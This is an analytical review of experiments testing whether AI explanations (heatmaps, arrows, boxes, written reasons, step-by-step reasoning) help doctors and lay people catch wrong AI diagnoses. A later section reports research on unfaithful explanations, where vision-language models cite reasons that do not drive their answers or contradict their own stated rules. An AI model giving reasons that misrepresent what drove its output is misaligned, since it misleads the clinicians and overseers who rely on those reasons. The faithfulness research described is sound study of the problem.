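Most of the extra over-diagnosis was probably mild. For retinopathy of at least moderate severity, the doctors' sensitivity, the share of diseased cases they caught, rose from 79.4% alone to 87.5% with grades and 88.7% with grades and heatmaps. Their specificity, the share of other cases they correctly left unflagged, fell only from 96.6% to 96.1% and 95.5%. Adding heatmaps to the grades raised sensitivity by about one point and lowered specificity by about half a point, which looks more like a small shift towards diagnosing disease than a better ability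 to recognise it. But these figures measure the heatmaps' effect on error detection only indirectly, because they group patients by disease, not by whether the model was right.

### Heatmaps shown before the AI's answer

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed participants the heatmap before the AI's answer. The participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers (the staff who take X-rays and, in some countries, also report on them). Each reviewed three examinations, chosen at random from a set of 21 covering the arm, wrist and hand, and decided whether anything was abnormal. They answered first from the image alone, again after seeing a Grad-CAM heatmap, and a third time after seeing the AI's answer and its percentage confidence.

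The AI had done well on laboratory images but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. In one abnormal case it gave the wrong answer with 99.3% confidence. The model would be useless in a clinic, but it gave the researchers many errors to study. The table shows average accuracy at each stage.

| | Plain image | After heatmap | After AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
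| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

On examinations that the AI got wrong, accuracy fell with the heatmap by 5.7 points among students and 3.1 points among radiographers, before either group had seen the AI's answer. Seeing the answer then raised both groups' accuracy considerably when the AI was right and lowered it slightly further when it was wrong, as one would expect if people were partly copying the answer.

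In Rainey and colleagues' study, students' average accuracy across all examinations fell from 49.9% to 45.6% after they saw the heatmap, while radiographers' accuracy stayed at about 57%. These results do not support the broader claim in the paper's discussion that the heatmap generally lowered accuracy. The paper reports combined accuracy of 52.2% before the heatmap and 52.8% after it, but the second figure is doubtful because the two groups' correct decisions after the heatmap add up to 362, while the paper lists 383 for the combined group.

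The clearest result was for examinations with a real abnormality. In the researchers' statistical analysis, accuracy on these fell significantly from 65.9% to 57.6% after readers saw the heatmap, and rose to 72.4% after they saw the AI's answer. The paper reports no significant change for the examinations that the AI got wrong, so the losses in the table could be due to chance. On abnormal examinations, the heatmap may have lowered accuracy by colouring an area away from the fracture and making readers doubt what they had seen. Rainey and colleagues point to the coarseness of heatmaps, which Saporta and colleagues had measured.

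Participants also saw the heatmap before they knew whether the model had classified the limb as normal or abnormal, so they had no answer to check. A coloured patch could have indicated a fracture or a healthy-looking area. Most tools show the answer and the map together, so the reader knows what the map is supposed to explain.

Other features of the experiment make small differences hard to trust. About 43% of participants used a mobile phone and only 3% used a diagnostic workstation, which may be why their unaided accuracy was close to chance. They judged the heatmap image by image, but the AI's answer applied to a whole examination, so the last column of the table does not measure quite the same thing as the other two.

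Participants' trust in AI fell over the session, from 4.1 to 3.4 on a five-point scale among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. They had evidently noticed that something was wrong with the system, but this did not help them identify which answers to reject.

### Arrows, boxes and similar cases

Marked regions should be easier to check than heatmaps, because they show where a finding in the patient is supposed to be. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested arrows, one kind of mark, with 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Every doctor received a written diagnosis with each of eight chest X-rays, and half of the X-rays, chosen at random, also had arrows pointing to the finding. A senior radiologist had prepared the diagnoses and arrows, but the researchers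 told some doctors that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the internal and emergency doctors. The gain among radiologists was 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The radiologists had little room to improve, since they were correct about 95% of the time when they saw arrows and believed the advice came from an AI. But the arrows also seemed to help radiologists substantially on the hardest of the six X-rays the researchers analysed.

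These figures cannot show whether arrows help doctors catch errors, because all the advice was correct. Gaube and colleagues counted doctors as accurate when they agreed with it, so a doctor who accepted all the advice without looking at an X-ray would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped doctors find the disease and confirm the diagnosis, or they may have made the advice look more authoritative.

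Gaube and colleagues used only correct advice because they wanted to study an ideal tool and feared that a few errors among eight cases would make doctors dismiss the tool. They expected wrong advice would have misled these doctors too. In an earlier experiment with the same cases, participants often failed to reject inaccurate advice.

In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) showed 220 physicians chest X-rays with correct or incorrect diagnoses from a simulated AI. Each diagnosis came with one of two kinds of explanation. According to *AI influences diagnostic decisions*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), local explanations drew a box around the pneumonia or other abnormality, while global explanations showed images from similar past cases. The physicians could accept, modify or reject the advice. RSNA also reports that a panel of radiologists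 had chosen the cases to resemble everyday practice.

When the AI's advice was correct, doctors were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with similar cases. When it was incorrect, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, so doctors misdiagnosed about three-quarters of these cases with either format. Doctors also agreed with the AI faster when they saw boxes, whether or not it was right.

The boxes seem to have done more than make doctors more willing to agree. If doctors had distinguished correct from incorrect advice equally well with both formats, the rise from 85.3% to 92.8% in accepting correct advice should have come with a drop to about 15% in their accuracy on incorrect advice. That accuracy stayed at 23.6%. The boxes may therefore have helped doctors confirm correct findings, as Fok and Weld's account of verifiability would predict, without helping them reject false ones. This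 calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes that every wrong diagnosis after wrong advice meant the doctor had accepted the advice, when some doctors may have rejected it and chosen another wrong diagnosis.

Both groups in this experiment saw an explanation, so the comparison shows that boxes and similar cases had different effects, but not whether either was better than showing the diagnosis alone.

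### False marks on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied how an AI tool's false marks affect radiologists. A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in a brain artery that can burst. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms on 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries, once with a commercial AI tool that marked suspected aneurysms and once without it, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had a false mark, usually on a loop in a vessel or the slightly widened origin of a small branch, which are normal structures that can look like aneurysms.

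The radiologists rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The table shows how often they gave falsely marked places a 1, which the researchers call "unremarkable". Each group had three readers and 30 ratings.

| | Without AI | With the false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (residents with up to a year of neuroradiology) | 63.3% (19) | 23.3% (7) |
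| Moderately experienced (certified radiologists) | 60.0% (18) | 46.7% (14) |
| Very experienced (certified neuroradiologists) | 63.3% (19) | 63.3% (19) |

Only the inexperienced readers' ratings changed significantly. With the tool, these readers also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the falsely marked places, compared with 9 without it. For patients, that would mean more scans and more worry about a normal artery.

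However, the false marks more often made inexperienced readers less sure than convinced them that an aneurysm was present. A rating of 2, "likely not present", did not count as unremarkable. When the researchers grouped ratings into absent (1 or 2) and present (3 or 4), inexperienced readers correctly cleared 66% of patients without an aneurysm, down from 81%, which was not a significant change.

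The correct marks helped the same readers, who found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the tool. The readers considered a missed aneurysm much more serious than a false alarm. By that standard, inexperienced doctors may be better off with the tool despite its false marks. Very experienced readers had little to gain because they already found 94% of the aneurysms without help.

Parts of the set-up probably encouraged readers to rely on the tool. Before the first session, the researchers showed them five scans on which the AI was right, to build trust, and told them to look at the marks before the original images. But half of the scans contained a false mark, so an attentive reader could have learned to be suspicious. With only three readers in each group, one unusually trusting resident could account for much of the difference between groups.

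Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A better explanation would not remove that legal pressure, since they would already doubt the finding.

### Separating the mark from the verdict

Kim and colleagues compared reading with the AI's marks to reading without AI. The tool reports an aneurysm by marking it, so the experiment cannot show whether readers responded to the claim that an aneurysm was present or to the outline that drew their eyes there. A written warning of "possible aneurysm, left middle cerebral artery" might have had the same effect.

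To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers need to keep the AI's verdict the same and add the explanation for only some readers or cases. To measure whether the explanation helps readers catch errors, they must do this for both right and wrong verdicts. The experiments meet these conditions to different degrees.

| | Comparison | Wrong AI output? | Isolates the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
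| Jabbour and colleagues | Scores with or without heatmaps | Yes, by design | Yes |
| Sayres and colleagues | Grades with or without heatmaps | Yes, the model's own errors | Yes |
| Rainey and colleagues | Plain image, then heatmap, then answer | Yes, the model's own errors | Only for a heatmap without an answer |
| Gaube and colleagues | Diagnosis with or without arrows | No | Yes, for correct advice |
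| Prinster and colleagues | Boxes or similar cases | Yes, by design | Only one format against another |
| Kim and colleagues | Marks or no AI | Yes, selected false marks | No |

None of the table's experiments on marked regions meets both conditions. The obvious next step is to repeat the arrow experiment with some wrong diagnoses and wrong arrows. Researchers could also test a correct diagnosis with an arrow in the wrong place, which would show whether doctors look where it points or treat any arrow as a sign of quality. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the hotel-review experiment gives a reason to include this control, since highlighting random words had brought most of the benefit of highlighting the influential ones.

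For a tool such as the aneurysm detector, researchers could tell one group only that the scan contains a suspected aneurysm and show another group where it is. Because the location is part of the tool's advice, the second group would have more of the answer as well as a way to check it. The experiment could measure the effect of adding the mark to the verdict, but not how much of that effect came from the extra advice and how much from being able to check it.

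Sequential designs like that of Rainey and colleagues have a different limitation. Every participant saw the heatmap before the AI's answer, so the experiment measures the heatmap's effect before the answer appears. It cannot show whether the heatmap made participants more or less likely to follow the answer, because no group saw the answer without the heatmap.

### What heatmaps did for readers with different expertise

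Current evidence suggests that heatmaps do not reliably help clinicians discover that an AI answer is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested biased models under conditions that should have made errors unusually easy to spot, with large errors and highlighting in plainly irrelevant places, but found no clear evidence that heatmaps protected clinicians from them. In a subtler error driven by the model's prior, the heatmap would highlight the lungs, giving the clinician even less to notice. The evidence that heatmaps make wrong answers more credible is also weaker than critics sometimes imply. Over-diagnosis of healthy eyes fits that explanation, but the biased-model experiment does not support it. Much of the harm came from the AI's answer itself, which misled clinicians with or without a heatmap. However, Senoner and colleagues reported that heatmaps improved radiologists' performance.

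Marked regions have a clearer benefit when they are right. They helped doctors without radiology training agree with correct diagnoses, and residents using the aneurysm tool found more aneurysms. When a mark is wrong, the reader has to judge the marked region without help, which takes knowledge that an inexperienced reader lacks. A neuroradiologist can recognise an outlined vessel loop as a loop, but a resident may know only that the software marked it as an aneurysm.

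The same pattern appears in how often people changed their minds. In the radiography experiment, students said the heatmap had changed their decision 23.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. After the AI's answer, the figures were 32.7% for students and 19.3% for radiographers. Less experienced readers seem to give the AI more weight, which helps them when it is right and hurts them when it is wrong. But the radiographers gained slightly more than the students from the AI's correct answers, so how readily people change their minds does not alone determine who benefits.

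Experience does not fully protect clinicians from being misled by AI errors. Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong AI suggestions on mammograms, given without explanations, misled even very experienced radiologists. The three neuroradiologists who ignored the false aneurysm marks were working in their own specialty, on structures they could identify without the software. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment were also treating a condition they knew well, but their task was much harder, and they got more than a quarter of their judgments wrong without any AI.

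## Written explanations of medical images

Doctors have to guess what the colours on a heatmap mean, but a written explanation can name a finding, such as an irregular border or an enlarged heart, and connect it to the diagnosis, so they know what to look for. Two large experiments published in 2026 tested written explanations on doctors, and their results seem to conflict. In one, primary care physicians diagnosing skin conditions benefited least from an AI's answer when it came with written reasons. In the other, radiologists diagnosing scans benefited most when the answer came with step-by-step reasoning.

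### Lay people judging moles

The skin experiment first appeared as a preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Nature Medicine published the final article on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news item from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's university department. Besides physicians, the researchers recruited 623 people with no medical training. These participants studied a short tutorial on the signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and then decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus, an ordinary mole.

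The AI was an image classifier, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it was right on 10 of the 12 shown to each person. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some people saw nothing more, while others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images with the same label as the prediction, or a few written reasons.

The classifier could not generate text, so the researchers sent its label and the photograph to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and asked it to explain the diagnosis. They did this whether the label was right or wrong. Their prompt asked for the criteria GPT-4V was certain of and nothing else, which left little room for doubts or evidence against the label.

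The researchers randomly assigned people either to answer alone before seeing the AI or to see the AI from the start. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from answering alone to answering with the AI's help.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
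| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a report on the published article, gives the same figures for written reasons and the same loss for the prediction alone. The Grad-CAM and similar-image figures come from the preprint.

With every format, people accepted more of the AI's wrong answers as well as more of its right ones. Overall accuracy still rose because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong.

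A rough calculation suggests that the formats differed only in how readily people accepted the AI's answer. People working alone were right about 70% of the time. If that rate was the same for photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong, discrimination (d′) with the AI's help was between 0.93 and 0.95 for all four formats. The criterion moved from −0.33 with the prediction alone to −0.50 with written reasons, a clear shift towards acceptance. People working alone probably did worse on the photographs that fooled the AI, which would lower every d′, but the four values would still be close.

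The difference between written reasons and the bare prediction is less certain than it looks in the table. Neither the larger gain nor the larger loss was statistically significant on its own, but the combined effect was. The gap between the change on right answers and the change on wrong ones was 34.5 points with written reasons and 23.2 with the prediction alone, a difference of 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6). The equivalent difference for Grad-CAM was under two points and could easily be due to chance, so heatmaps had little effect on these readers.

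Across all formats, the AI's help raised accuracy on ordinary moles by 11.1 points and on melanomas by only 0.5, which was not significant. It therefore reduced false alarms but did little to help people spot cancer.

### Plausible reasons for a wrong label

Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness, but participants did not see the ratings. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people gained about 11 points more from written reasons than from heatmaps and about 9 more than from similar images. A poor heatmap may confuse a layperson, while a poor paragraph still reads well. Zewe adds in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

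GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but more often cited ambiguous ones. In one case the classifier labelled a dysplastic nevus, a harmless mole that looks irregular, as melanoma. GPT-4V supported the label by pointing to the mole's uneven shape, border and colour. A layperson could see in the photograph that the mole was lopsided and conclude that the diagnosis was correct.

This person has checked only whether the feature is present. To judge the diagnosis, they also need to know how often the feature occurs in harmless moles. Suppose 80% of melanomas and 60% of dysplastic nevi have uneven halves. Uneven halves then favour melanoma by a likelihood ratio of only 0.80 / 0.60, or 1.33. Fok and Weld's maze with three exits poses the same problem, since confirming that a path to one exit is valid does not show that it is the shortest path.

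The similar images all had the predicted label, so a person given a wrong prediction of melanoma saw three melanomas and no moles for comparison.

### Physicians and the floor under their accuracy

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a much harder task. Each physician saw 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, with no list of options beyond autocomplete. Most cases came from four diseases: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma. The AI was right in about 79% of cases.

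Working alone, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases. This rose by 25.8 points when they saw the bare prediction, 21.6 with Grad-CAM, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with written reasons. The 8.1-point difference between the bare prediction and written reasons was not statistically significant, with an interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better for written reasons. Digital Health Insights reports the same gains for these two conditions.

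The ranking also depends on the measure. When a case counted as correct if any of the three typed diagnoses was right, physicians gained 48.8 points with Grad-CAM and 45.0 with the bare prediction. Written reasons still came last, at 36.9. The results therefore indicate that written reasons did not help physicians more than the bare prediction, but they don't establish that the bare prediction was best.

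When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own training and resisted the errors. Columbia DBMI also describes expertise as a safeguard against such errors.

However, they were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 points. They were probably right even less often on cases the AI also got wrong. A physician who first typed "eczema" for a case of Lyme disease, then switched to the AI's wrong answer of "psoriasis", has followed the AI's error, but their accuracy has not changed. To show resistance, the researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

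They did classify some participants as "deferential", meaning they were correct only on cases the AI also got right. This is a reasonable sign of overreliance for lay people, but for physicians it mostly reflects the difficulty of the task. Physicians had an 11.5% chance of being right without the AI and two or three AI errors to catch, so roughly three-quarters of them would count as deferential even if they ignored the AI completely.

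The same problem affects the comparison between the physicians and 320 medical students who did the same task. Students were 6.7 points more likely to be deferential, after adjustment for self-rated knowledge of skin disease and other characteristics. They may have trusted the AI more, or they may have been less able to find the right answer when the AI was wrong.

Seeing the AI's output first seemed to make physicians more deferential, particularly when it included written reasons, where the deferential share rose by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues regard this as a risk even for experts. But the experiment divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, or about 19 per group, so the increase amounts to about four people. The increase was not statistically significant, and the order made no difference to final accuracy.

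Written reasons may also have helped physicians judge their own accuracy. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with text, compared with 0.08 without AI. Judging by the reported significance levels, these correlations compare physicians with one another, so they suggest that with text, the more accurate physicians were also the more confident ones. That could make a less accurate physician readier to refer a patient to a dermatologist, but it does not show that anyone became suspicious of a particular wrong answer.

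### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2026) reports the experiment that favours written explanations. It recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of almost 14 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine's Image Challenge, a public series of teaching cases. Each case had a short written history and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses as free text.

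A control group of 24 worked without a language model. The others saw advice from GPT-4, which had received the history and the images. The researchers prompted it in three ways. The standard prompt asked for a diagnosis. The second asked for a differential diagnosis, which listed five possible diseases in order of likelihood with a comment on each. The third asked for a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation, known as chain of thought.

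The table shows how each format performed. "Followed" means that the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's, or the first item on its list.

| | Standard answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's diagnosis right | 75% | 65% (first item) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
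| Followed right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Followed wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was clearly different from zero, with an interval from 5.3 to 19.2 points. Radiologists who saw this reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard answer, though the interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the difference was 7.0 points and its interval included zero.

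In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, when the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they saw full reasoning and 30.6% if they saw the standard answer. The full reasoning was about three times as long, averaging 189 words compared with 63. The paper concludes that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but the table doesn't support this for the comparison with the standard answer.

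Errors in the reasoning did not make readers less likely to accept a correct diagnosis either. They followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step explanation contained errors and 90.8% of the time when it didn't. The two figures come from different cases, and a radiologist who already recognises the disease may not care about a flawed argument for it. Still, readers who were using the reasoning to check the diagnosis should have hesitated more when the reasoning was wrong.

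Reasoning does seem to protect against errors when compared with the list of five diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it 80% of the time. This is surprising, because doctors learn to write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named diseases looks complete and discourages people from thinking of others. In their published example, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass behind it and tumours elsewhere. She had a melanoma of the eye, but GPT-4 listed only metastatic carcinoma, three diseases of the eye socket and sarcoidosis. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the second was right, and some radiologists still followed the first.

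The evidence that reasoning improves error detection therefore comes from a comparison with a format that made detection worse. It also rests on only four wrong diagnoses from the step-by-step prompt. Twenty-three radiologists saw each one, for a total of 92 decisions, but one unusually believable mistake could change the result.

### Where the radiologists' gain came from

The prompts changed GPT-4's diagnoses as well as its explanations. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right with the step-by-step prompt and 15 with the standard prompt, while the first item on the list was right in 13. Some radiologists therefore received better advice, regardless of what they thought of the reasoning. If one extra correct diagnosis raised radiologists' accuracy on that case from 40% to 90%, their average over the 20 cases would rise by 2.5 percentage points, about a third of the advantage of the step-by-step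 answer over the standard one.

The model alone was also more accurate than every group of radiologists, so radiologists could improve just by copying the model more often, as Bansal and colleagues had warned about earlier experiments. The acceptance rates fit this explanation, since the reasoning group accepted the model's correct diagnoses somewhat more often than the standard group did and accepted its wrong ones about as often.

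In one analysis, Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the advice's quality by adjusting for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were right. Readers who saw reasoning still had about 1.7 times the standard group's odds of a correct diagnosis. This suggests that the format had an effect, but not that it helped readers catch errors, because the result combines cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong.

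In another analysis, Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the diagnoses and explanations were right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was then 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the standard answer, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with reasoning. Reasoning had lost its advantage, and the list did slightly better. The researchers point out that this selection removes the cases where advice mattered most. The percentages are consistent with a set of eight cases, and because accuracy was so high, the model was probably right on all of them. We therefore can't tell from this analysis whether reasoning helps radiologists catch errors. The results do suggest that the style of explanation made little difference when every format gave the same good advice.

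When the researchers also adjusted for how long radiologists took, how much advice they read and how much they typed, the reasoning group's lead over the standard group shrank to about 2.5 points. Since reasoning is long by nature, adjusting for length may remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

Another limit is that the written history of the woman with melanoma already reported the mass behind her eye, the tumours in her liver and the changes in her spine. GPT-4 could reason from that text, and a radiologist could check its reasons against the same text without looking closely at the scan. It is harder to check an explanation of a faint shadow that no one has yet described.

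### How far the two experiments disagree

The skin experiment kept the AI's label the same and added different explanations to it, so it isolates the effect of the explanation. The radiology experiment compared three complete styles of advice. Even its standard answer usually included a sentence or two of reasons, so it compared short text with long text. A hospital choosing how to prompt a language model would want to compare complete styles. The skin experiment is better designed to test whether an explanation helps people catch errors, though the physicians' low accuracy removes much of that advantage.

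The two estimates are compatible, since a benefit of two or three percentage points would fit both. Compared with a bare prediction, the effect of written reasons on physicians' accuracy lay between −20.7 and +4.4 points. Compared with a standard answer, the effect of long reasoning on radiologists' accuracy lay between +0.3 and +14.2 points. The true effects may still differ because the tasks and readers were so different, but these results do not establish that they do.

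Neither experiment found that text made experts noticeably better or worse at catching errors. When the classifier was wrong, physicians given written reasons were 2.8 points more accurate than those given only the prediction, but the interval was wide (−9.3 to +14.9). Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses equally often with short and long text.

Explanations may slightly improve specialists' overall accuracy when they read images in their own field. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when the predictions came with explanations. Thirty-four did better with explanations and 20 did worse. The accuracy figures don't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. In *Dermatologist-like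 explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), explanations that combined text with marked regions raised dermatologists' confidence and trust.

### Whether stated reasons match what changes the answer

Readers who treat a written reason as evidence usually assume that the model relied on it. In the skin experiment, the classifier could not have relied directly on the written reason, because it chose the label before GPT-4V wrote the explanation. The radiology experiment used one model for both the diagnosis and the explanation, but its published example of step-by-step reasoning begins with the diagnosis, so the steps that follow could not have produced it, as in Marusich and colleagues' experiment.

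Researchers can test whether a vision-language model relies on the reasons it gives by changing what it cites and asking again. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) automates this test for everyday photographs. Its software asks a model a question about a photograph and then asks for the reason behind the answer. Another language model picks out a visual feature from that reason, and an image editor alters only that feature. If the model cited a yellow traffic light, for example, the editor makes the light green. The software then repeats the question.

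A language model acting as judge gives each edit two marks. The prediction mark, $P_i$, is 1 if the new answer fits the edited image and 0 if it doesn't. The explanation mark, $N_i$, is 1 if the new explanation reflects the change. The score for a set of $k$ edits is the average product:

$$\text{CCS}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}P_i N_i$$

A model therefore passes an edit only if both its answer and its explanation respond properly. Across 120 examples, five models scored from 0.44 (Llama 3.2 Vision) to 0.67 (Gemini 2.5 Flash), so even the best failed on about a third of the edits.

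A failure doesn't always mean the explanation was unfaithful. Suppose a model calls a man a doctor because he has a stethoscope, and the editor replaces it with headphones. If he still wears a white coat, "doctor" remains a sensible answer, and the stethoscope may have been one of several real reasons. The scores also depend on which language model chooses the edits and marks the results. When Ding and colleagues replaced that model, Gemini's score fell from 0.67 to 0.56. The scores suggest that cited features often don't control the answer, but the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.

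Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, tested the role of expectations more directly. They coloured a known share of each object in black-and-white line drawings. They asked vision-language models to state a rule, such as how much of an apple must be red for it to count as red, and to name the object's colour. A model follows its own rule if it names the colour whenever the coloured share reaches its threshold and answers "white" otherwise.

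GPT-5-mini's answers contradicted its own rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a strong usual colour. In one example, it set the threshold at 50% and described the apple as mostly white, but still answered "red". It estimated the coloured share accurately when asked, so misjudging the amount of colour can't explain the contradictions.

The drawings also included plain shapes, which have no usual colour. After allowing for differences in the drawings, Nemitz and colleagues found that all five models followed their rules less often for objects in their usual colours than for shapes. The gap was 5 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 25 for GPT-5 and between 29 and 32 for the other three. When a drawing had no colour, four of the models named a colour for 15% to 25% of the familiar objects but never for shapes.

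Nemitz and colleagues gave a similar task to 173 people and describe them as faithful to their rules. That description is generous, because they judged people against the threshold implied by their behaviour, not the one they stated. People who stated a rule at the start set the threshold at about 60% on average but behaved as if it were 33%. The researchers attribute the difference to a known tendency to overestimate how much of a picture is coloured. By the stated thresholds, people often broke their rules too. Their lapses did not come from expectations about the object, since it made no difference whether the drawing showed a familiar object or a shape.

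### How fluent text can hide a prior-driven error

These tests used photographs and line drawings, so their percentages do not carry over to X-rays. They do show how written reasons can fail exactly when a model's prior causes an error. The model may describe the image correctly and state a sensible rule but still give the answer its prior favored, and a reader who sees only the description and the rule has no reason to object.

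The description in a medical report may also be wrong. In the earlier example, an AI tool rates pneumonia as heart failure in a patient with obesity. If that tool were a vision-language model that writes a rationale, it might report an enlarged heart, prominent blood vessels and fluid at the bases of the lungs. These phrases are standard in descriptions of heart failure, so a model could write them from the diagnosis alone, much as the models in *Mirage* described images they had never received.

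If the written explanation for a diagnosis is an enlarged heart, but the heart is plainly of normal size, a radiologist can see the error and reject the diagnosis. This is an advantage over heatmaps, which contain no statement that a reader could find false. Borderline features are harder to check. On a poor-quality X-ray, a slightly large heart and a hazy lung base fit several diseases, and the text leads the reader to interpret them in one way. Xu and colleagues suspect that a phrase such as "irregular border" has this effect on lay people, who then interpret an unclear photograph in line with the AI's label.

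A doctor is unlikely to find the real cause of the error in the written rationale. The model used the patient's weight as a shortcut, but a rationale that gave weight as the main reason would sound weak, and training on medical reports favours sentences about hearts and lungs. Nemitz and colleagues cite work by Balasubramanian and colleagues in which models' written reasoning rarely mentioned biases that came from the image, compared with explicit cues in the text of the question.

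Changing the input gives a better chance of exposing a rationale that doesn't reflect what drove the diagnosis. A developer could remove the patient's weight from the request, or edit the X-ray so that the heart is clearly small, and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it is still heart failure after the heart is made small, the enlarged heart cited in the rationale was probably not decisive. This test works best over many cases. The edited X-rays need to look real, or the model may respond to signs of editing.

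Both reader experiments used GPT-4 models from early 2024, which are much weaker than those available in late 2026. Newer models should give readers fewer wrong diagnoses, which would make written reasons look better in overall accuracy. At the acceptance rates in the skin experiment, written reasons improve lay people's overall accuracy more than a bare prediction does whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the advantage of written reasons would grow from 2.9 points to more than 4, but people would still accept more of the AI's remaining errors than they would with a bare prediction.

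Newer models may also give more faithful reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the smallest gap between familiar objects and shapes, and it never named a colour for an uncoloured drawing. But GPT-5 had a gap of 25 points, so more capable models don't necessarily give reasons that match their behaviour. More faithful reasons would help a reader only if they also exposed the weak step in the argument. If a model faithfully reports that it diagnosed melanoma because the mole is lopsided, the reader still has to know that harmless moles can be lopsided.

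## Explanation formats that have improved error detection

Explanations helped people reject wrong AI answers in some experiments, most of them outside medicine. In the most successful experiments, people could check the answer against something, such as the walls of a maze or a photograph of a faultless circuit board. A format can also reduce overreliance by making people suspicious of every answer, so it is equally important that people still accept right answers.

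### Mazes that are easier to check than to solve

People may accept wrong answers from an AI because checking them takes too much effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with mazes. Its premise was that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of an error, so an explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone. Many earlier explanations did not make checking much easier. For example, reading an AI's argument about a passage can take about as much effort as reading the passage.

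Each maze had four exits, and only one could be reached from the starting point. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Half the participants saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw its path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the main experiment, with 340 people, the drawn path made no clear difference in 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes, but in 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. The estimated difference was 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). If this figure is in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were nearly six times as high without the path. The path also raised overall accuracy in these larger mazes, so people were probably not just rejecting more answers.

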